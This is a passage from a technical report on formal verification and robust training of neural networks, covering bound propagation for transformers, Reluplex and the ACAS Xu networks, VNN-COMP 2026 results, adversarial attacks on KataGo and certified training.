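An inequality of this kind is called a *cutting plane*, because it cuts off points that the relaxation allows but the network can't reach. Choosing which ones to add is hard. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and many more groups of three or four, so a program can't include inequalities for every group. MN-BaB, described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), combines multi-unit constraints with a dual solver. α,β-CROWN also adds cutting planes. Both programs combine them with branch and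 bound, which also gets past the barrier, by splitting the problem into cases until few units can still switch.

### Why transformers are harder

A *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, represents each token as a vector and updates the vectors through a series of blocks. In each block, an operation called attention compares tokens by multiplying a "query" vector from one by a "key" vector from another. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the block uses these weights to mix information from different tokens.

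Attention multiplies two uncertain values that depend on the same input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies an uncertain value by a known weight. If the query and the key both equal x1, their product is x1², which lies between 0 and 1 in the example square. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for the two factors being equal, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues propose adjustable linear bounds for these products, much like the adjustable slopes for ReLUs.

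Softmax adds another problem, because bounding each weight separately ignores the rule that the weights add up to 1. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three weights, in the ranges 0.5 to 0.7, 0.3 to 0.5 and 0.2 to 0.4. The ranges alone would allow the second weight to equal the first. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is always larger than the second.

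*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives the best bound available to a verifier that has only an interval for each score. The paper proves that the worst case for a weighted sum of softmax outputs occurs when each score is at one end of its interval. With 20 tokens there are about a million such combinations, but sorting the tokens by their coefficients in the sum reduces the candidates to a number proportional to the number of tokens. On small attention models for images, the resulting verifier matched or beat α-CROWN and branch-and-bound methods with a fraction of the computation. Any tighter bound has to come from tracking how the scores depend on one another, or on the values they multiply.

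The models in these tests are tiny. The vision transformers in VNN-COMP have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters (the weights and constants set by training), while the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million.

### Results on GPT-2

Zhang, Huang and colleagues tried to bound GPT-2's outputs with a more flexible kind of zonotope, in which the symbols can be multiplied together. It can represent a product such as x1² exactly and include the rule that the attention weights add up to 1. But multiplying two descriptions with 1,000 terms each produces a million terms, which makes the method impractical after a layer or so. The researchers therefore approximate all the earlier layers at once with a linear formula around the original input, keep the largest terms, and add a margin for the error.

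They allowed every number in every token's vector to change by up to ε and measured how often they could certify that one head of the attention mechanism would still give the most weight to the same token. The "attack limit" below is the share of cases in which sampling and PGD found no change in that token, so no sound method could certify more. GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters, and BERT-tiny is a much smaller language model. Layers are numbered from zero.

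| Model and layer | ε | Attack limit | New method | CROWN | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, layer 1 | 0.002 | 95.0% | 92.5% | 51.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 0 | 0.001 | 72.7% | 70.2% | 43.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 small, layer 1 | 0.001 | 78.1% | 47.9% | 0.2% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 0.0005 | 90.9% | 41.1% | 0.8% | 10.7% |

Adding one layer of GPT-2 small made CROWN nearly useless, because the errors in its softmax bounds grew too large during back-substitution. The new method also fell well short of the attack limit in that test, where it kept 128 of the 6,144 terms in its linear formula. The researchers attribute most of the gap to the dropped terms. On GPT-2 medium, each sample took about 45 minutes.

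For the full GPT-2 small model, the test was whether the predicted next token would stay the same with ε = 0.002. In 45 of 50 samples, it stayed ahead of the other tokens among the model's original top 20. This 90 percent success rate matched the limit set by attacks, so it could not be improved. Against the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, successes dropped to 20 of 50, mainly because the method uses a cruder bound for the remaining tokens.

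These are the most advanced results in this report on a complete GPT-style model, but they aren't strict proofs. Beyond the first layer, Zhang and colleagues estimated the linear formula's error by sampling and multiplied it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2 to set the margin. They found no counterexample in 450 checks of the output, but these checks don't rule out an error larger than the margin. They also give a formula for a guaranteed margin, which is much wider.

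The region around a sentence is also too small to contain any other sentence, because a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest replacement token.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use regions that do contain other sentences. For each token, they take the vectors of its synonyms and include every point between them. They acknowledge that verifiers can't yet propagate such a region through a full language model, because the bounds often become too loose. Instead, they work on one layer at a time and build each layer's region from the values that sample sentences produce there.

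*Interpretable replacement networks* are simpler networks that researchers train to imitate part of a language model so that people can read its internal features. The specification requires the replacement's output to stay within δ of the original's at every point in the region. For one type of replacement network at layer 1 of GPT-2, the verifier proved a typical δ below 1, which is about as much as the model's own values can shift when the wording changes. The proved δ was larger at later layers, but so were the largest differences that attacks found, so loose bounds aren't the only cause of the increase.

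Such results could be combined into a proof about the whole model only if each block's possible outputs fit inside the region already checked for the next block. They don't yet, and at layer 6 the checked region was about five times too small. Even with perfect bounds, many specifications people might want would be false, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction in 21 percent of cases when the researchers replaced one word with a synonym.

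*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a narrower approach at the scale of GPT-2, checking one small circuit, a part of the network that carries out a particular task, on a finite list of prompts. Each prompt fixes which tokens the circuit's attention heads select, so the rest of the calculation can be done in exact fractions. In the version without a final normalisation step, the logits are a linear function of the circuit's final vector. This makes it possible to calculate how much each number in that vector can safely change, meaning without changing which token wins. For each rival token, the gap between its logit and the winning logit is divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' output weights, and the smallest result is the limit. If the only close rival is 3 behind and the differences add up to 60, any change below 0.05 is safe. This limit is exact,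 but it applies only to the final vector and the listed prompts.

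## Exact verification by splitting into cases

Bound propagation proves only that y ≤ 3 in the example network, because it has to approximate every unit whose sum can be positive or negative. A verifier can avoid approximating a unit by separately considering the case where the unit is on, so its output equals its sum, and the case where it is off, so its output is 0. If the specification holds in both cases, it holds for the whole region.

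Exact verification searches over cases, each of which fixes every ReLU as on or off. Within a case, the network is a linear function, and the inputs that produce that on-off pattern satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Finding the largest output in a case is therefore a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even with thousands of variables.

A verifier can prove "y ≤ 2.5" like this:

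1. *h1 off.* Then y = h2, which is at most 2.
2. *h1 on.* Then y = x1 + x2 + h2. Using the upper line for h2 still gives only y ≤ 3, so the verifier splits this case again.
   - *Both on.* Then y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
   - *h1 on, h2 off.* Then y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.

Every input falls into one of the three final cases, so y never exceeds 2. The verifier didn't have to split the case with h1 off, because one bound covered both states of h2. Splitting a case only when its bound is too loose is called *branch and bound*. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) states the general rule as a lemma. If the smaller cases together cover the original one, ruling out a counterexample in each of them rules it out in the original.

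The lines x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0 separate the cases, cutting the square into four triangles, and y is linear on each. Some verifiers compute such pieces directly. One of them, NNV, can return the complete set of counterexamples instead of a single one. For "y ≤ 1.5", the counterexamples lie in three of the four triangles.

### Why the worst case is hard

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, and that every other problem with quickly checkable solutions can be translated into this one. No known algorithm solves all such problems in time that grows only moderately with their size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

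The proof that a problem is this hard usually starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle asks for a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". To turn it into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, and give each clause one unit. For this clause, the unit is

max(0, c − a − b)

which equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Let the output y1 be 1 minus the sum of these units, so that y1 reaches 1 only if every clause is true.

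The network's inputs can also be fractions, which the puzzle doesn't allow. A second output, y2, therefore sums max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) over all inputs x. This expression is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input with y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also quickly decide whether any given puzzle has a solution.

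VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles in a similar way, with 2 to 100 variables. Half of the puzzles have a solution. Ladner and colleagues report that four programs settled all 100. Because the verification problem is NP-complete, no program can be guaranteed to be fast on every network unless P = NP, but we can infer little from this about how long a particular network will take.

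### Encoding a ReLU with an integer

General-purpose optimisation software can do the case analysis if someone writes the network in a form it accepts. For a unit with sum z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the usual encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0
h ≥ z
h ≤ u·δ
h ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the second and fourth lines force h = z. If δ = 0, the first and third force h = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. Together with the linear layers, these lines describe the network exactly. The result is a *mixed-integer program*, because only some of its variables must be whole numbers.

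The software first lets δ take any value from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. This relaxation has the same effect as using the upper line, so the bound in the example is again y ≤ 3. The software then tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately.

Better values of l and u make the relaxed problem tighter, so it helps to compute them carefully beforehand. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN does this by computing the bounds with α-CROWN and passing them to a commercial mixed-integer solver.

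### Reluplex

Before 2017, exact tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex raised the limit to hundreds of units by delaying the splits. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which starts with values that violate some of the constraints and fixes the violations one at a time. Reluplex also allows a unit's output to be temporarily inconsistent with its sum.

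Suppose Reluplex is searching the example network for an input with y ≥ 1.6, which would break "y ≤ 1.5". In simplified form, the search could go like this:

1. All values start at 0. Since y is too low, raise y and h1 to 1.6.
2. Now h1 is 1.6 but its sum is 0. Raise the sum to 1.6 by setting x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.6.
3. The sum for h2 is now 0.4, but h2 is still 0. Raise h2 to 0.4, which makes y = 2.

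Everything is now consistent, so (1, 0.6) is a counterexample, and the search never had to split a case.

Sometimes the repairs keep undoing one another, so Katz and colleagues had the program split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. The program also kept tightening the limits on each unit, which often showed that a unit could only be on or only be off. After splits on about 10 percent of the units, this tightening often determined whether each of the others was on or off. When an early split caused a contradiction, the program could undo several later splits at once.

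Reluplex was compared with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, taking 2 to 93 seconds each. Two of the other solvers answered none, two answered two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three. Gurobi was fast on the questions it could answer without splitting into cases and ran out of time on the rest.

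### The ACAS Xu networks

The main test used the 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had been developing the system around a lookup table that needed over 2 gigabytes of memory, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The networks replaced the table and needed less than 3 megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its heading and the two speeds. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use. The outputs are scores for five options, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to either side, and the system chooses the option with the lowest score.

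An earlier certification method had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which left the points between them unchecked. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many networks:

| Property | Proved | Violated | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 1 | 35 | 0 |
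| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Six properties, each of a single network | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The 35 violations turned out to be acceptable, and reflected a poor specification more than a fault in the networks. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice, so if an aircraft is already turning, "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away.

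The other violation was in a network used for large vertical separations when the previous advice was "weak left". It should either repeat that advice or output "clear of conflict", but after 11 hours Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither.

Katz and colleagues describe the networks as an early prototype, so the bug was in a research model, and it isn't clear that anyone ever deployed the networks. They still became the field's standard test. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) still builds on the algorithm, extending it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

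The 41 proofs in the first row of the table took about 110 hours in total. In the 2026 contest, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems. The first 45 problems in the results list all hold, and they appear to be the property from that first row on the 45 networks. The verifier PyRAT settled each of them in under three seconds. Some of the speedup comes from faster hardware, but most of the methods are also new.

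### Branch and bound on graphics processors

Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers do a lot of work on each case. Most of the leading verifiers now use bound propagation instead. Its bound for a single case is often looser than the best linear program would give, but a graphics processor (GPU) can compute bounds for many cases at once. The usual loop is:

1. Search for a counterexample, for instance with PGD.
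2. Bound the output over the whole region, and stop if this proves the specification.
3. Choose a unit, and replace the case with one where the unit is on and one where it is off.
4. Bound the new cases in parallel and discard those that are proved.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on the remaining cases until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

The choice of unit matters because a useless split leaves two cases, each as hard as the original. A simple rule is to estimate how much looseness each unit adds and split the unit with the largest estimate. The estimate is the largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU, multiplied by the unit's influence on the output. This gap occurs at z = 0 and equals −l·u/(u − l). It is 1 for both units in the example, but only about 0.1 for a unit whose sum lies between −0.1 and 2.

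The Relusplitter problem set in VNN-COMP shows how much verification depends on the number of units that can switch. Its networks were rewritten to compute the same functions with more of these units. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 problems, but PyRAT settled only 94.

**Using the split constraints.** A split simplifies a unit and also provides an inequality. If h1 is off, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0. Ordinary bound propagation ignores this inequality, which can make its bounds much looser. Suppose the specification is "y ≥ x1" and both units are off. Then y = 0, so the verifier has to show that x1 is never positive. The box alone allows x1 = 1, so the bound is only y − x1 ≥ −1.

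β-CROWN, another component of α,β-CROWN, adds the inequalities to the bound with a multiplier β for each. Both sums are at most 0, so adding a positive multiple of them can only lower the right-hand side, and the bound stays valid. With the same β for both,

y − x1 ≥ −x1 + β·(x1 + x2) + β·(x1 − x2) = (2β − 1)·x1

Setting β = 1/2 gives y − x1 ≥ 0, which proves the case. The program tunes the multipliers and the slopes from α-CROWN together by gradient ascent.

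**Shrinking the region.** A bound that fails to prove a specification can still rule out part of the region. In the example, y ≤ x1 + 2 at every input, so a counterexample to "y ≤ 2.5" must have x1 above 0.5. In that part of the square, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, and the upper lines become 0.8·z + 0.4. Adding the two gives y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8, which is at most 2.4. This proves the specification without splitting any unit.

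α,β-CROWN gained a technique of this kind, Clip-and-Verify, in 2025. Its developers report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) that it more than halved the problem size and running time when they verified networks that certify the stability of a control system.

**Cutting planes.** Closed cases can also help the verifier with other cases. Suppose it has shown that no counterexample has unit 3 on and unit 8 off. In the integer encoding, this becomes the cut δ3 ≤ δ8, which tightens the relaxation in every other case. α,β-CROWN infers cuts from its own search in this way. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, records similar facts as logical clauses, a technique taken from programs that solve logic problems like 3-SAT.

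**Splitting the inputs.** A verifier can divide the box of inputs instead of the states of the units. To prove "y ≤ 2.5", cutting the square at x1 = 0 gives upper bounds of about 1.33 on the left half and 2.67 on the right. Cutting the right half at x1 = 0.5 gives upper bounds of 1.8 and 2.4, so three boxes are enough.

But this method can't prove "y ≤ 2", which is also true. At the corner (1, 1), y is exactly 2 and h2 is about to switch on. Any box around that corner includes some inputs with h2 on and some with it off, so the bound stays slightly above 2 (2.005 for a box with sides of 0.01). Splitting the units proves "y ≤ 2" in the same three cases as before.

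Input splitting also becomes impractical with many inputs, because halving each of d inputs once produces 2^d boxes. PyRAT therefore splits the inputs of small networks and the ReLUs of larger ones. Functions such as the sine have no on and off states, so α,β-CROWN divides the range of values entering them.

### VNN-COMP 2026: rules and scores

VNN-COMP runs each program on cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for every problem. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and running out of time carries no penalty. The organisers then rescale the points in each problem set so that the best program gets 100, and add up the scores from all the sets. A program can therefore get 100 without settling every problem, as α,β-CROWN did when it settled 38 of the 60 problems in one set.

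The regular track had 24 sets with 3,373 problems, chosen by a vote among the entrants, so the maximum score was 2,400. An extended track had six more sets. These are the results for six of the 13 programs, with the counts of proofs and violations covering the regular track only:

| Program | Regular score | Extended score | Proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 600.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
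| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 574.0 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 478.0 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | – | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 271.3 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | – | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, settled 94 percent of the regular problems and Vibecheck 92 percent. The small safeNLP classifiers account for nearly a third of the problems, and both programs settled all of those. Without them, the shares are 91 and 88 percent.

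Most of the winner's lost points came from one set of small vision transformers. Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems in that set, while no other program reported more than 123. The proposers had already removed the problems for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof was unlikely to be caught. Discounting ACT's result would raise the scores of both leaders without changing their order.

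These scores probably overstate what an ordinary user would achieve, because the developers chose the settings for their own programs. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 regular problem sets, and Stanley Bak, one of Vibecheck's two developers, helped propose three.

### Vibecheck

Bak and Doug Wehbe, of Stony Brook University, built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call the program "vibe-coded", a term for software made by describing what it should do and letting a language model write the code. Vibecheck combines bound propagation, zonotopes, mixed-integer solving and adjustable slopes with a GPU branch-and-bound solver that they describe as "maybe new".

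α,β-CROWN grew out of a series of research papers that began with CROWN in 2018, and Vibecheck settled only 56 fewer regular problems. It also had no answers marked incorrect in that track. Most of its methods come from published research, so the result says more about how quickly an AI system can turn known ideas into competitive software than about its ability to invent new ones. Bak is also one of the contest's organisers, but the scoring is automatic and the code is public.

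### How much does splitting add?

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much splitting helps, because SuperSimple uses CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits a case. In the 16 regular sets where SuperSimple has results, it proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,607. SuperSimple proved nothing in two of these sets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where the proposers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. Without those two sets, the totals are 544 and 1,341.

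Bound propagation alone proved about 40 percent as many properties as the full system. Splitting doesn't explain the whole difference, since α,β-CROWN also uses cutting planes and mixed-integer solving, and ran on a GPU while SuperSimple did not. The gap also varied widely between benchmarks. SuperSimple proved 120 properties to α,β-CROWN's 121 on a set of malware classifiers, but only 54 to its 139 on ACAS Xu.

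### Large networks and small regions

The largest network in the contest was the image classifier VGGNet-16, with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, and Vibecheck proved 16. The properties range from changes to a single pixel value to changes to all 150,528, so some are probably easier to verify than the network's size suggests. If only one value can change, the inputs to check form a short line segment, and most units probably stay on or stay off along it, which leaves few cases to check.

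A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. On the tiny vision transformers, α,β-CROWN settled only 123 of 200 problems within the 100-second limit for each. Every input value could change in these problems, and attention is harder to bound than a ReLU.

On the regular track, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 209 problems correctly. Five sets of image classifiers account for 190 of them, including 22 problems on networks that researchers trained to be provably robust.

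## Training models to meet a specification

A verifier checks a model but can't change it, so engineers need a different model if a property is false or too hard to prove in the time available. They can edit the existing weights or retrain the model so that the specification influences the weights from the start.

Ordinary training minimises the *loss*, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are on average over the training examples. Most of the methods below change what the optimiser minimises.

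### Adversarial training

*Adversarial training* replaces each training input with the worst input near it. The optimiser looks for weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average of max L(f(x′), c) over x′ in X(x)

where x is a training input, c its correct label, X(x) the allowed region around x, and L the loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* put the problem in this form in 2017. Finding the inner maximum exactly would be far too slow, so the training program approximates it with PGD, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at the point PGD found. With ten PGD steps per example, training takes about eleven times as long, because every step needs its own gradient.

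This method can train the example network to meet the specification "y ≤ 1.5". The output is y = v1·h1 + v2·h2, where training can change the weights v1 and v2, which both start at 1. The loss is the amount by which y exceeds 1.5. If the search first returns (1, 1), where h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and y = 2, training lowers only v1, because v2 doesn't affect y at this input. Training stops when v1 reaches 0.75, which gives y = 1.5. But the output at (1, −1) is still 2. A second search finds that input, and a second round of training lowers v2 to 0.75. The specification then holds everywhere.

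Two rounds are enough because only two units need correcting. In a large network, nobody knows how many related failures remain after the first few are fixed. The most thorough test of this comes from the board game Go.

### Patching a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves, and a search to look ahead. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Search is measured in visits, and a recent version plays better than any human with 64 visits per move.

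In 2022 researchers trained a second program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. One early attack got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers fixed that with a hard-coded rule that forbids passing while useful moves remain. The *cyclic attack* was harder to fix. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the attacker won 97.3 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

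Such a bug seems easy to fix in Go, because the rules are exact, KataGo is far stronger than people, and a novice can learn to defend against the cyclic attack from a short explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

*Training on known positions.* In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions, 0.08 percent at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original attacker. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it lost 94.1 percent of its games to a May 2023 version of KataGo that used no search. But when the researchers trained the attacker further, it learned variants that KataGo had not trained on. They also found a different weakness, the "gift attack", in which KataGo gives away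 two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the newer attacks to the training data, but another cyclic attacker still beat the May 2024 version.

Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it had trained on. The attacker from the last round still won 42 percent of its games against the final version at 65,536 visits. A new attacker that had never played the intermediate versions did well against the final version at low visit counts, and training it took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train that version.

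At the time, KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that this might prevent it from evaluating large rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. A retrained cyclic attacker also beat this program. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits.

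| Defence | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Known positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
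| Vision transformer | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, but none of them removed the class of failure. The fresh attacker's win rate against the nine-round version fell sharply when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, gives a similar but smaller drop for the December 2023 version, from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the rings it had trained on but failed on rings with a different size or a different group inside, differences that people barely notice.

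One plausible reason is that rings almost never occur when KataGo plays itself, so the network misjudges them in many different ways. An attacker finds and exploits one or two of these errors, which gives the defender no examples of the rest. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might correct them all, but finding attacks takes a lot of computation. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, and using defences that keep learning while an attacker is probing them.

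Work since 2024 hasn't settled the matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) mixes transformer and convolutional layers to help with patterns that span the whole board, which raised the model's win rate in ordinary 19×19 games from 53.6 to 60.9 percent. Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid of this type that resisted a set of cyclic positions better but not completely. KataGo has since gained a transformer network, and *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, credits it with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That claim is about ordinary play, and the only real test of whether the network resists attack would be to train a new attacker against it.

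Two news stories from the summer of 2026 are easy to misread as evidence. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July. He had a two-stone head start and apparently won by normal play. In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves. This fits the known attacks, but *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), a user-uploaded article about the livestream, includes no game records and doesn't identify the version of any program.

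### Certified training

PGD can miss the worst input, so adversarial training may not lower the worst-case loss. *Certified training* uses bound propagation to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss and lowers that bound instead. A low enough bound also proves that the model meets the specification for every input the bound covers.

The bound must be quick to compute, because the program needs it for every training example, and it must have a gradient with respect to the weights. Kohli and colleagues explain that interval bounds meet both conditions. In 2018, contrary to most expectations, Gowal and colleagues used interval bounds to reduce the proved error rate on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 below that of earlier methods. Their training starts with ordinary examples and gradually enlarges the region around each one, because the bounds for a full-sized region would at first be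 too loose to guide changes to the weights.

Training on a loose bound can restrict a model more than the specification requires. In the example network, with both output weights at 0.75, the true maximum of y is 1.5, so the specification "y ≤ 1.5" already holds. But h1 and h2 can each reach 2, so the interval bound is 0.75·2 + 0.75·2 = 3. Certified training with intervals therefore keeps lowering the weights until they reach 0.375, where the bound is 1.5. The true maximum is then only 0.75, half of what the specification allows. If the correct output at (1, 0) is 1.5, the model now outputs 0.75 there.

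For a simple upper limit like this one, engineers could avoid the loss by adding a final step that caps the output at 1.5. They could then prove the limit immediately with intervals, and the cap changes only outputs that were too high. Local robustness has no such easy fix, because a classifier's label has to stay the same around each image and still change somewhere between classes.

A blend of the two kinds of training reduces the cost. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) defines a method called MTL-IBP, which uses the loss

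(1 − α)·(loss at the input found by an attack) + α·(loss computed from interval bounds)

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is training on interval bounds alone. For values in between, the trained network's interval bounds are usually too loose to prove much, but a stronger verifier can prove properties that those bounds can't.

To see how α works, keep the example's two output weights equal to a single number v, and suppose that fitting the data adds a penalty of (1 − v)², which pulls v towards 1. The attack loss is the amount by which the true maximum, 2v, exceeds 1.5. The bound loss is the amount by which the interval bound, 4v, exceeds 1.5. Minimising the total gives these results:

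| α | v | True maximum | CROWN bound | Interval bound | Cheapest proof of y ≤ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 | Splitting into cases |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | CROWN |
| 0.4 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.125 | 1.5 | Intervals |

The specification is true in every row. A larger α makes it faster to prove but makes the model less accurate, so the best α depends on how much time the verifier will have.

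There are other ways to blend the two losses, such as mixing the logits before computing a loss. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that these methods reach about the same certified accuracy when tuned for it. The paper also studies using the same losses to make models withstand attacks when nobody plans to prove anything about them.

### Certified accuracy on images

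Ladner and colleagues report results for six image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, which the problem set's contributor calls state of the art. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of small photographs, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. For each model, α,β-CROWN tried to prove local robustness on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. "Wide" networks have more units in each layer.

| Images and largest change per pixel value | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
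|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ordinary classifiers label well over 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Accuracy is more than ten percentage points lower for the models trained for changes of 2/255 and nearly 40 points lower for those trained for 8/255. A classifier that is wrong on more than two images in five would be unacceptable in most applications, even with proofs of robustness for some of the other images.

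The results do not show whether the wide or the normal network for 2/255 is more robust. The wide network scores lower, but this may only reflect the verifier's time limit. If every timed-out image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61 percent and the normal one 72.62 percent. The timeouts across the six models also used nearly 35 days of computing without producing a result, so verification now limits progress in certified training.

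Networks with a special structure have done better at 8/255. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reports a certified accuracy of about 40 percent for SortNet, whose design guarantees that changing each input by at most ε changes each logit by at most ε. The proof then takes only one run of the network, because if the winning logit leads every other by more than 2ε, no allowed change can alter the label. This design restricts what the network can compute. SortNet's standard accuracy was similar to that of the models in the table.

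A certified accuracy of 66.04 percent is measured on one set of test images. A similar share of new images from the same source is likely to be robust, but each new image needs its own proof.

### Training until a proof succeeds

When the specification covers a single region with few dimensions, engineers can aim for a proof of the whole thing. The usual method is a loop:

1. Train the model on sample points from the region.
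2. Run a verifier on the specification.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, add it and some nearby points to the training set, and return to step 1.
4. If the verifier finds a proof, stop.

The nine rounds of Go training had the same structure, with a trained attacker in place of the verifier. An attacker's failure to win doesn't prove that no winning attack exists, so the researchers could never tell when it was safe to stop.

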